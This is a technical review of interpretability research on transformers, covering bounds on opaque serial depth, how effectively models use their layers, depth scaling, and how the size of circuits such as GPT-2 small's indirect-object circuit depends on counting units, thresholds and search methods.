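A long sum needs several steps because a gate takes at most two numbers. The circuit adds the numbers in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, so a sum of n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. A neuron that reads a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions multiplies all of them by its weights in one step, then adds the 4,096 products in 12 steps, since 2¹² = 4,096. An attention head's sum over 256k positions takes about 18 steps.

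Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through the whole of Gemma 3 1B, a 26-layer model with a stream of 1,152 dimensions. In 22 of the layers, attention reaches back only 512 tokens. The longest path through one of these layers has 169 steps:

| Part of the layer | Steps |
|---|---|
| Four normalisations of the stream, 17 steps each | 68 |
| Attention | 71 |
| MLP | 28 |
| Two additions to the residual stream | 2 |
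| Total | 169 |

The other four layers attend to the whole text and take 181 steps each at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. The input embedding, the last normalisation and the output matrix add another 48 steps, which brings the total to 4,490. Doubling the text length would add only 8 steps, two in each full-attention layer, while one more layer would add about 170.

The true figure may be much lower. Opaque serial depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the network, and finding that circuit is probably intractable. Any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues use one based on the network's own operations. They also released a program that calculates such a bound from a network's code in seconds. It gives 5,728 for Gemma 3 1B, 28 per cent more than the count by hand, because it misses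 some shortcuts. For example, it may count adding an offset as a separate step when the preceding sum could have included it.

### How the bound depends on the architecture

In a standard transformer, every opaque path ends at the next token, because the token is readable text. Other designs allow longer paths. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the following growth rates, up to a constant factor, for L layers, T tokens and a stream of D dimensions:

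| Architecture | Longest opaque path |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D |
| Transformer with C steps of latent reasoning | C · L(log T + log D) |

In latent reasoning, the model feeds its final activation back in as the next input instead of writing a token. If nobody can interpret these activations, each step adds the depth of a whole forward pass. A memory that stores uninterpretable activations from one session to the next removes the bound on serial steps.

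The upper bound on DiffusionGemma's serial steps depends heavily on what counts as interpretable. This text diffusion model starts from a block of random tokens and revises them all together over as many as 48 rounds. It passes the current tokens and one extra vector per position from each round to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) applies the automatic calculator to DiffusionGemma and to Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model whose architecture DiffusionGemma adapts, with texts of 256k tokens. The upper bound for Gemma 4 is 21,235 steps. For DiffusionGemma, it is 23,571 if the intermediate tokens and vectors count as interpretable and 608,016 if they don't. The larger figure assumes all 48 rounds, but the model typically stops after 12 to 16.

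Engels and colleagues argue for the lower figure. When they limited each vector to a mixture of the eight most probable tokens, the model performed as well as before on their benchmarks, so those tokens carry nearly everything that matters between rounds. Many of the eight were hard to interpret, but a stricter cut-off, keeping only tokens with a probability above 3 per cent, also preserved performance. Most of the tokens that remained were guesses at the final text.

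The calculator's bounds are a poor guide to small differences between architectures. Gemma 4 26B A4B has a higher bound than the larger Gemma 4 31B, whose bound is 13,750. The 26B model is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many small MLPs, while the 31B model has no such routing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had found the opposite, with 4,096 steps for a mixture-of-experts model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. But their mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and processed 512 tokens, while Gemma 3 12B had 48 layers and processed 128k, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts.

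### Redwood Research's version

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a variant that developers could calculate before they train a model. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, call it NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. A path ends at an output that meets three conditions. The model must have first learned to produce it by imitating material people can understand, such as text or code. The output's vocabulary must not have grown since then. And the model must not have been trained to use the tokens as a code for another kind of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning afterwards doesn't change the result, even if it makes the model's written reasoning illegible.

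Sheffield and colleagues also allow more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and they cap the circuit at 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer with a stream of d dimensions and a text of S tokens, they give the approximation

NLS depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. They use Gemma 3 1B as their worked example too. Putting its dimensions into the general formula gives about 2,000 steps, less than half the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues count with their gates. Neither number is wrong, but a figure computed with one set of gates can't be compared with a figure computed with the other.

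Across open-weight models, NLS depth correlates strongly with the number of layers, because width and text length enter the formula only through logarithms. At 256k tokens, quadrupling the stream's width from 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions raises the steps per layer only from 75 to 83. Kimi-K3 is an exception, with more steps per layer because some of its layers update a running state from token to token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is another, but Sheffield and colleagues attribute its high figure to a flaw in their definition, because the figure comes from long chains of operations that each take very little compute.

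For ordinary transformers, counting gates adds little information beyond counting layers. It is more useful for looped, recurrent and diffusion models, where it isn't obvious what one layer is.

### Gate steps and reasoning steps

A gate step is an operation on two numbers, while a hop, such as getting from "Imagine" to John Lennon, is an operation on concepts. A hop doesn't correspond to any fixed number of gate steps. The longest path through a layer of Gemma 3 1B has 169 gate steps whether the layer looks up a fact or merely copies a word from an earlier position. Nearly half of those steps belong to normalisation (68 in the table and another 14 inside attention), which only rescales vectors.

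The bound is also too general to be very informative about one representation. If a linear probe reads a concept after layer 4 of Gemma 3 1B, the model computed that concept in at most 19 + 4 × 169 = 695 serial steps, not counting the probe. The same limit applies to everything else in the stream at that point, including the identity of the input token, which took no computation. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so information can also pass a layer with only the two additions, but the bound counts the longest route even if the concept took a shorter one.

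A limit on the whole model's depth can show that a task can't be done in one forward pass, if someone has proved that the task needs a deeper circuit. Few such proofs exist, and some are conditional. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning in a well-known class of decision problems, which low-depth circuits can't solve if certain widely believed but unproven conjectures are true.

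### Which layers build on earlier ones

*Effective depth* is the number of layers that contribute substantially to an output, according to a stated test. It matters here because a layer that doesn't use the outputs of the previous ten layers doesn't lengthen any chain of serial steps. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran several such tests, mostly on Llama 3.1 70B and mostly with ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions.

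They first compared the size of what each layer adds with the size of the stream it adds to. This ratio stays fairly level through the first half of the network, drops sharply around the middle, and rises again in the last few layers. The direction of the additions also changes around the middle. Through most of the first half, they tend to point against the stream's existing contents, which suggests that the layers erase features. In the second half they tend to point along those contents, which suggests that the layers strengthen existing features. This is only indirect evidence about computation. The stream grows as layers add to it, so a contribution of the same size gives a smaller ratio in later layers, and a small change can still decide between two answers.

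Their next test was an intervention. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer s and measured how much the contribution of each later layer l changed:

effect of s on l = ‖c(l) − c̄(l)‖ / ‖c(l)‖.

Here c(l) is what layer l normally adds to the stream and c̄(l) is what it adds when layer s is missing. Csordás and colleagues took the largest value over all positions and prompts, to avoid missing a layer that matters only occasionally. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later layers a good deal, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. Yet layers in the second half mattered about as much as the others for the prediction. They conclude that these layers do important work but do it largely independently of each other. If so, a chain of dependent steps might pass through only a few of them, however many there are.

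They then skipped layers only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect, except for some layers near the very top. The model would therefore have to compute any result that later tokens reuse, such as a subtotal, in the first half. The logit lens results are consistent with this, because the lens's predictions start to approach the model's final ones at about the layer where the influence on later tokens disappears.

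A variant of the skipping test comes closer to measuring serial depth. Csordás and colleagues removed one layer's contribution from the input of a later layer without letting the change affect the layers in between. This isolates the later layer's direct dependence on the earlier one. Most pairs of layers showed little direct dependence, but a few showed much more, often between layers that were far apart. These pairs may be connections within multi-step mechanisms like the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues described. Linking them into chains for a particular representation would give an estimate of its serial depth, though Csordás and colleagues didn't do this.

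### Looking for composition in harder problems

If a model solves a problem in parts and combines the results, the later parts should depend on later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this by replacing the residual stream at one token and layer with an average from other text, which shows up to which layer the model still uses information from that token. In a sum with several terms, all the tokens mattered equally until about the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, and the terms needed last were not used for more layers than the others. The pattern for a two-hop question was less clear.

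They also compared many problems by means of a *depth score*, an average of the layer numbers weighted by each layer's importance:

depth score = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l).

The importance e(l) measures how much skipping layer l affects the processing of later tokens. It stayed about the same for MQuAKE questions with more hops and for harder competition problems from the MATH dataset. The comparison used 20 examples at each level.

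The depth score can stay the same when the number of serial steps grows, so a constant score doesn't show that the model fails to break problems into parts, as Csordás and colleagues infer. Suppose a model answers a two-hop question with lookups in layers 5 and 9, and a four-hop question with lookups in layers 4, 6, 8 and 10. If all the lookups matter equally, the score is 7 for both questions, although the second takes twice as many serial steps. This happens because the score measures where the important layers lie, not how many form a chain. With 20 examples at each level, it could also miss a modest shift.

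Finally, Csordás and colleagues compared models of different sizes by training a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. Each layer of the larger model was easiest to predict from the smaller model's layer at the same relative depth. They interpret this as the larger model doing the same kind of work in smaller steps. The match shows that the two models develop their representations in a similar order. It doesn't rule out extra computation in the larger model, since a map can predict most of an activation and still miss a small part that holds a new result.

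In small networks trained from scratch on mathematics, by contrast, later steps of a calculation did use more layers, particularly in a design that reuses the same layers several times. Csordás and colleagues show only four examples, but their result agrees with that of Yao and colleagues, whose multi-hop networks used about one more layer for each additional hop. Networks can therefore use depth to compose steps if their training requires it.

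### Layers that average out their errors

Deeper models perform better, so the extra layers must do something useful even if they don't add serial steps. One explanation is that many layers estimate the same thing and their errors partly cancel. The idea goes back to Veit, Wilber and Belongie, who argued in 2016 that residual networks behave like ensembles of relatively shallow networks.

The additive stream makes this possible. With two sublayers f₁ and f₂ and an input h₀, the output is

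h₂ = h₀ + f₁(h₀) + f₂(h₀ + f₁(h₀)).

Information can go around both sublayers, through either one, or through both. These routes aren't fully separate, because f₂ receives the sum of its inputs. Each further sublayer doubles the number of routes, so n sublayers have 2ⁿ routes, most of which pass through about half of the sublayers. Gemma 3 1B has 52 sublayers in its 26 layers, and only one route passes through all 52. The upper bounds above are based on this longest route, but a network may rely mainly on much shorter ones.

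Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, put this explanation in quantitative form. They fitted the prediction error, or loss, of about 200 language models with the formula

loss = a/m^α + b/ℓ^β + c/D^γ + L₀,

where m is the width of the model, ℓ its number of layers and D the amount of training data. L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid. The exponent for depth, β, came out at 1.2 ± 0.3, so the part of the loss that depends on depth falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. With an exponent of exactly 1, doubling the layers would halve it.

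Averaging would produce this exponent. Suppose each of ℓ layers makes its own estimate of the same change to the stream and contributes 1/ℓ of it. If the estimates have independent errors with variance σ², the error of their average has variance σ²/ℓ. Near the best prediction, the loss grows with the square of the error, so it is proportional to 1/ℓ. This argument doesn't require any layer to use another layer's result.

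The activations of real models also fit this account. In Pythia-410m, 99.6 per cent of tokens receive changes of similar size from all the middle layers, and the few that stop changing early are usually the first tokens of a document. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer changes the stream less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Consecutive changes point in nearly unrelated directions, which counts against the alternative that layers take small steps along a smooth path. To test that alternative, the researchers trained small residual networks to imitate deeper ones. The exponent rose to about 3 after enough training when the deeper network followed a smooth path, but stayed near 1, as in the language models, when each of its layers did something unrelated to the others.

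Still, the evidence is indirect. Liu and colleagues based the loss formula on earlier findings and theoretical arguments rather than deriving it from first principles, and they acknowledge that another mechanism could produce the same exponent. Averaging is also compatible with composition, since a model may have a few groups of layers with different functions and average out errors within each group. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which Pythia-12b should complete with "Seattle". After corrupting the tower's name, they restored single activations and found two groups of layers where this helped. One group seems to recall facts about the tower, and the other seems to extract the city. A network like this might use dozens of layers for a chain of two steps, and adding layers would enlarge both groups without lengthening the chain.

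### Do harder problems use more depth?

Two studies have tested directly whether language models use more of their layers on harder problems, and they disagree. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found no consistent change. They compared HellaSwag (choosing how an everyday description continues), GSM8K and AIME24, a contest for strong high-school students, in Qwen2.5 models and related versions trained to write long chains of reasoning. Their three measures of effective depth are

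- the layer where the average contribution switches from opposing the stream to reinforcing it
- the layer where the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final prediction falls below half its maximum
- the layer where the lens's five most probable tokens first overlap with the model's final five by more than 30 per cent.

For the 14B base model, the first measure gives layer 27 on HellaSwag and layer 30 on both sets of maths problems. The second gives layers 40, 40 and 42, and the third gives layer 45 on all three. The models trained on long reasoning had no greater effective depth than their counterparts, so their better results probably come from writing more steps rather than from deeper computation at each token.

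The three measures disagree about where effective depth ends, as the results for the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K show (with layers numbered from 0):

| Model | Layers | Change of direction | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 20 | 22 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 20 | 25 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 32 | 41 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 46 | 58 | 60 |

For the 14B model, the lowest and highest estimates are 13 layers apart. In a 1.5B model trained on long reasoning, the KL measure gives layer 1 on GSM8K but layers 20 and 24 on the other two sets. Hu and colleagues call the measures somewhat unstable. All three measures also cover the whole stream and average over many tokens, most of which are probably no harder in a contest solution than in an everyday description.

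Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) made difficulty easier to control in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* by generating short stories containing only family relations, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth". They then asked for the relation between the two people at the ends of the chain. The chains had 2 to 10 hops, and the answer was always a single token, so all the computation of interest took place in one forward pass.

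In some larger pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the logit lens recovered the right answer several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. In most smaller models, the curves for all chain lengths began to rise at the same layer. Even in the larger models, the answer may appear later for long chains only because its signal is weaker.

Curth and colleagues also used patching. They changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "uncle", then restored the original activation at one position and layer to see whether the original answer returned. In longer stories, restoring the activation at the changed word stopped bringing back the original answer at an earlier layer, so the information had moved to other tokens by then. The models therefore seem to spread the computation over more layers by starting it earlier. On average, the information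 also reached the final token at an earlier layer in longer stories, but this last pattern didn't recur with more varied family relations.

Training on the task made the differences clearer. Curth and colleagues first finetuned GPT-2 and Pythia models with LoRA, which here changed only the attention sublayers, and by a limited amount. The lens still found answers to short and long chains at similar layers, but patching showed that the models used more layers to combine information in longer stories, starting earlier and finishing later. When Curth and colleagues instead retrained all the weights, both tests showed that the models used more of their depth for longer chains. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on chains of 11 to 15 hops, while the LoRA models handled them. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully retrained models had already used all their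 depth on the lengths they were trained on.

They think Hu and colleagues missed the effect because their tasks differed in too many ways and their measures averaged over too many tokens. This is plausible, though the effect in pretrained models is small enough that both results could be right. Hu and colleagues measured where the network as a whole switches from building features to refining them, and that point may stay the same even when one answer uses a few more of the layers before it. The evidence that networks use more layers on harder problems is strong for networks trained on the task and weak for general-purpose models.

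### Absolute and relative layer numbers

Researchers report an onset layer either as a number, such as layer 14, or as a fraction of depth, such as 50 per cent. The upper bound that an onset layer sets on serial depth depends on the number rather than the fraction. The number is also enough for comparing concepts within one model. Anyone repeating an intervention needs to know the number and whether the count starts at 0 or 1.

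Relative depth is better for finding corresponding stages in models of the same family. Csordás and colleagues found that layers match by relative depth, and in the table above the change of direction comes between 69 and 75 per cent of the way through all four models. Relative depth is less reliable for comparing models from different families. Curth and colleagues found that kinship relations become readable at markedly different relative depths in models with similar architectures.

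Fractions of depth can also be misleading at the two ends of a network. Liu and colleagues found that the first and last layers of the Pythia models make large changes at every model size, while the changes in the middle shrink as models get deeper. The outer layers may therefore do a fixed job that isn't spread over more layers in deeper models. A concept that forms in the first layer takes one layer in any model, but it appears at 3.6 per cent of depth in a 28-layer model and 1.6 per cent in a 64-layer one, so the number of layers is the better comparison near the input.

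Neither the layer number nor the fraction of total depth is enough to compare serial depth between models of different sizes. Suppose a concept has its onset at layer 14 of a 28-layer model and at layer 32 of a 64-layer one. The onset layer is more than twice as high in the larger model, but the chain of steps may be equally long in both if the larger model spreads the same work over more layers. The onset is halfway through both models, but the larger model had room for 18 more steps by that point and may have used some of them. Converting layers into gate steps doesn't resolve this, because the number of gate steps rises almost in proportion to the number of layers.

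Two models with the same number of layers aren't necessarily comparable. Qwen2.5's 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers, but the 7B model has 28 attention heads per layer and the 1.5B model has 12. The larger model may do in parallel in one layer what the smaller one does in two. To compare a concept's serial depth in the two models, a researcher would have to intervene in each model to trace the intermediate results used to compute the concept.

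## How are the parts of a circuit counted?

A circuit's size depends on the network, but also on what counts as a part, how much of the behaviour the circuit must reproduce and how researchers search for it. One of the best-known circuits in a language model was published with 26 attention heads, but 13 of those heads reproduce the model's behaviour about as faithfully.

### The search, step by step

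In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues found this circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. They first chose a task, indirect object identification, in which the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". They generated many such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

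The next step was to build a contrasting input from the same templates, using three unrelated names so that no name appears twice and no single answer is right. This keeps the grammar the same and changes only the information the task depends on.

The metric was the logit of the correct name, "Mary", minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences, the model's average difference was 3.56, and it gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

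The researcher then scores the components by patching in activations from the contrasting input. Wang and colleagues developed a variant called path patching. It changes only what one head passes directly to chosen receivers, through the residual stream and the MLPs, and keeps all other heads at their original activations. They first looked for heads that directly affect the logits, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on back towards the input.

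Patching every connection separately is slow in a large model. A cheaper method, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates the effect from a gradient. For an edge from component u to component v,

change in M ≈ (z*ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥM,

where zᵤ is the output of u on the original input, z*ᵤ is its output on the contrasting input, and ∇ᵥM is the slope of the metric M with respect to the input of v. A single backward pass gives the slopes for all edges, but the estimate is only good where the metric responds roughly in proportion to the change.

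Finally, the researcher keeps the highest-scoring parts, ablates the rest and measures the faithfulness of what remains. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the whole search as one problem:

minimise the average of D(full model, circuit C), subject to 1 − |C|/|G| ≥ c.

D measures how far the circuit's output is from the full model's, |C| and |G| are the numbers of edges in the circuit and in the whole network, and c is the required sparsity, the share of edges the circuit must leave out. Researchers can instead fix the faithfulness and look for the smallest circuit that reaches it.

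### The circuit for indirect objects

The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found belong to seven groups. The table numbers the layers from 0, as they do:

| Group | Heads | Layers | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | 0, 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Previous token | 2 | 2, 4 | Record, on the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
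| Induction | 4 | 5, 6 | At the second "John", use that record to signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first came |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 7, 8 | Move this signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | 9, 10 | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 10, 11 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
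| Backup name mover | 8 | 9, 10, 11 | Copy names to the output if the name movers are ablated |

The longest chain of dependent groups runs from a previous-token head to an induction head, then to an S-inhibition head and a name mover, so by this count the serial depth is 4. A shorter chain starts from a duplicate-token head and has three heads. The whole circuit has 26 heads, spread over 11 of the 12 layers. Counting those 11 layers would overestimate the serial depth by nearly three times, and counting heads would overestimate it even more, because most of the 26 work in parallel with others in their group.

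The figure of four is provisional. Wang and colleagues note that later backup and negative name movers respond to earlier heads of the same kinds, which could lengthen the chain by a head or two. They also left the MLPs out of the circuit, although the task depends on them. Ablating the first MLP reverses the sign of the logit difference. Ablating the others one at a time does little harm, but ablating them all together lowers the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1. If the previous-token heads use the first MLP's output, the chain already has five components.

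### Heads, edges, neurons or features

A circuit can look large or small depending on the unit used to count its parts. The circuit Wang and colleagues describe contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, or 18 per cent. But each of these heads matters only at particular words, and Wang and colleagues treat a head at one token position as a node. Counted this way, the circuit contains 1.1 per cent of all pairs of head and position.

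Automated methods more often count edges. Bhaskar and colleagues split each head into four nodes, one for its output and three for the inputs it uses to decide where to attend and what to copy. The number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes, so splitting heads into more nodes quickly raises the total. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) uses a similar division and counts over 79,000 edges in Gemma-2-2B. The choice of unit can also change which of two circuits is larger. A circuit of five heads with 20 edges each has fewer heads but more edges than a circuit of ten heads with 3 edges each.

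Both of these studies treat a whole MLP as one node. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) instead count each neuron, arguing that neurons better reflect what a network computes. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so a circuit with one MLP node might contain a few neurons or thousands. Other researchers count sparse features, which are directions in the activations that a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to identify. These are often easier to interpret than neurons, but the size of a feature circuit also depends on the autoencoder, since one with a larger dictionary may split a single feature into several.

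Researchers also have to choose whether to treat token positions separately. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, point out that most automated methods add up an edge's scores over all positions, which distorts the ranking in two ways. If an edge scores 100 at one position and −100 at another, the sum is zero, and the search discards an important edge. An edge with a small effect at every position can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, adding up signed scores changed 17.1 per cent of the top 1 per cent of edges, compared with 3.9 per cent when only the sample of sentences changed.

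An extension of EAP scores each edge separately at each position, including the edges through which attention moves information between positions. In tests on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 41, its circuits needed orders of magnitude fewer edges than circuits without positions to reach similar faithfulness. Some of this gap comes from how edges are counted. A circuit without positions has to include an edge at every position, so an edge that is useful at only one position in a 12-token sentence is also counted at the other 11.

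Real texts vary in length, so position 5 can fall on a different part of the sentence in each one. Haklay and colleagues therefore label spans of text by their role and treat each span as one position. For example, "War" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another are both labelled as the subject. The number of parts in the circuit then depends on how finely they divide the sentences.

### Thresholds and replacement values

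Eight of the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit are backups, and their number depends on a cut-off that Wang and colleagues chose. After ablating the three name movers, they kept the remaining heads that affected the logit difference by more than 2 per cent and didn't already belong to another group. They call this choice arbitrary and report that the exact choice of backup heads makes little difference to how the circuit behaves, so we can't use that behaviour to justify counting eight rather than six or ten.

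Wang and colleagues compared their full circuit of 26 heads with a simpler one of 13, which has no backup or negative heads and only two induction heads and two duplicate-token heads. The smaller circuit's logit difference is within 0.1 of the whole model's, while the full circuit's falls short by 0.46, or 13 per cent. The smaller circuit would be better if faithfulness were the only requirement, but they prefer the larger one because they also want to include the heads that the model can fall back on.

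The count also depends on what value replaces a removed activation. Setting activations to zero gave them noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average values, so they replaced each activation with its average. In the original sentences one name always appears twice, so an average over those would preserve the fact that a name is repeated, and the heads that detect repetition might seem unnecessary. They instead averaged over sentences with three different names, which removes this information but preserves the grammar of each template. A head that only tracks grammar therefore wouldn't count as part of the circuit. The count of 26 includes only heads that help the model tell two names apart, and omits other components it needs to produce any name at all.

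### Noising and denoising

The direction of patching affects which parts a search can find. *Noising* starts from a run on the original input and replaces one activation with its value from the contrasting input. *Denoising* starts from a run on the contrasting input and restores one activation to its original value. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain the difference in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* by comparing components to logic gates.

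Suppose component B works only if both A₁ and A₂ supply their inputs, as in an AND gate. In the original run both do, so noising either one stops B, and the researcher finds both. In the contrasting run neither does. Restoring only one of them has no effect because the other is still missing, so denoising finds neither.

Now suppose either one is enough, as in an OR gate. Noising A₁ has no effect because A₂ still supplies B, and the reverse is also true. But restoring either one in the contrasting run is enough to make B work, so denoising finds both. Chen and colleagues add a third arrangement, in which each part contributes a share of the result:

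| Arrangement | Noise one part | Restore one part |
|---|---|---|
| AND (all parts needed) | Effect disappears | No change |
| OR (any part is enough) | No change | Effect returns |
| Additive | Effect shrinks | Effect partly returns |

In the invented example of the key, the three heads that each retrieve Carla form an OR gate, so ablating them one at a time changed nothing. The name movers in GPT-2 small and their backups are a real example of this arrangement. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent.

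A search that permanently removes parts as it goes can find one member of an OR gate. Once it removes A₁, B depends on A₂, so the search keeps A₂. If it tests A₂ first, it keeps A₁ instead. A method like EAP, which scores each edge with all the others intact, finds neither.

Chen and colleagues infer that two common requirements lead to different minimum circuit sizes. A circuit that reproduces the behaviour by itself needs every part of each AND gate, every additive part and one part of each OR gate. Some researchers instead require a circuit whose removal would destroy the behaviour, which needs every part of each OR gate, every additive part and one part of each AND gate. For example, if a result is the sum of a two-input AND gate and a ten-input OR gate, reproducing it requires three of the twelve input edges, while destroying it requires removing eleven.

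The network has assigned twelve edges of its capacity to a result that needs only three. A search that uses noising tends to find the smaller number, so it can miss a lot of duplicated work.

To find all the parts, Chen and colleagues ran each search in both directions, noising and denoising, and combined the results. An edge counts as part of an AND gate if only noising finds it, as part of an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and as additive if both find it. When the circuits had the same number of edges, removing the combined circuits from GPT-2 small did more damage than removing circuits found with noising alone, but the two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful.

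The labels are less reliable than their definitions suggest. If the noising search keeps many more edges than the denoising search, some additive edges will appear only in the noising set, and the method will mislabel them as AND. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping the same number of edges from each search, but the proportions of the three types still depend on the search method. A greedy search found nearly equal numbers of each type, while a search that learns a mask found mostly additive edges. We therefore can't use these proportions to tell how much redundancy a network has.

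### How far the search method changes the count

Different searches give different sizes even when the network, task and unit stay the same. Bhaskar and colleagues compared three in GPT-2 small. The first is ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. It goes through the edges one by one and removes any whose loss changes the output by less than a threshold. The second is EAP. The third is their own method, Edge Pruning, which gives every edge j → i a mask z between 0 and 1. Component i then receives the mixture

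z · (normal output of j) + (1 − z) · (output of j on the contrasting input).

The method freezes the model and trains all the edge masks together to keep the output close to the full model's while pushing more and more masks towards 0. It then rounds each mask to 0 or 1. Because the masks train together, the method can account for interactions between edges, which ACDC and EAP largely ignore.

On the indirect-object task with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning found a circuit that leaves out 98.8 per cent of the edges and is as faithful as an ACDC circuit that leaves out 96.8 per cent. The ACDC circuit has over 2.65 times as many edges, a difference due only to the search method. On simpler tasks, such as the indirect-object task with a single template, the two methods gave much closer results.

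When all three methods had to leave out 96.6 per cent of the edges, their circuits differed greatly in faithfulness:

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | KL divergence, 400 examples | Time, 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 0.88 | 5.2 hours |
| EAP | 3.47 | 3.66 | 21 seconds |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 0.22 | 46 minutes |

A lower divergence means the circuit behaves more like the full model. Bhaskar and colleagues report that a circuit choosing between the two names at random has a divergence of 0.69, so ACDC did worse than random choice at both sample sizes. The two circuits being compared, at 98.8 and 96.8 per cent, may therefore both reproduce the model rather poorly. The ratio between their sizes could be different under a stricter standard of faithfulness.

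It helps to test a circuit search on a network whose circuit is already known. Bhaskar and colleagues tried Edge Pruning on two models built with Tracr, a tool that converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. The two-layer model outputs the share of x's seen so far, and the three-layer model reverses a list. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits exactly. This is reassuring, but both models are tiny and implement one program each. A model trained on ordinary text performs many tasks and has backup heads, which makes its circuits harder to find.

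Methods with a random element can return different edges on each run. Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds on the indirect-object task. When Edge Pruning kept 1,000 edges, its circuits differed from one another in about 90 more edges, on average, with noising alone than with noising and denoising together. For EAP, the increase was about 5 edges. Bhaskar and colleagues found that the size and faithfulness of their circuits were very consistent across random starting masks. These findings are compatible because a search can choose a different member of an OR gate each time without changing the total number of edges, so a circuit's size can be more reproducible than the list of its parts.

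Some newer methods define the set of heads differently. *K-MSHC* (Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty, 2025) defines a minimum sufficient set as the smallest set from which *any* K heads are enough to bring performance back above a threshold. In the Gemma-9B experiments, K was 10, the threshold was only a quarter of the way from a reduced model's score to the full model's, and the heads outside the set stayed switched on. Read literally, any set of ten heads meets this condition, because restoring all ten gives back the full model. The reported set size must therefore come from the search procedure and from a further requirement that the model do poorly without the set. A head count of this kind isn't comparable with the counts of 26 and 13 in GPT-2 small.

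Sun avoids the cut-off by scoring every edge by the average change in performance when he ablates it. The result, which he calls a soft circuit, keeps information that a threshold would discard, but it has no size. Because the method scores one edge at a time, it can still miss the parts of an AND or OR gate, depending on the direction of patching.

### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets, or about 2 × 10⁴³, far too many to test. Adolfi and colleagues prove that a fast algorithm for finding circuits in neural networks in general is unlikely to exist. They study MLPs with neurons as the units and look for a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when all other neurons are set to zero. This problem is NP-hard even for a single input, so unless a widely believed conjecture is false, no algorithm can solve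 every case in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. Finding a circuit that works on all possible inputs is harder still.

Finding the smallest circuit remains hard even if the search is limited to shallow networks or small circuits, or if an approximate answer is enough. Adolfi and colleagues show that, under similar conjectures, no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or arbitrarily close to it in percentage terms.

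A *minimum* circuit is the smallest in the network that works, while a *minimal* circuit is one that contains no smaller working set. A network can have many minimal circuits of different sizes. Removing parts one at a time until no single part can be removed may not produce even a minimal circuit. Suppose one head raises the right answer's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing either head changes the score, so a search that tries one head at a time keeps both, even though removing them together would leave the score unchanged. The name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 small oppose each other in this way, though they don't cancel exactly.

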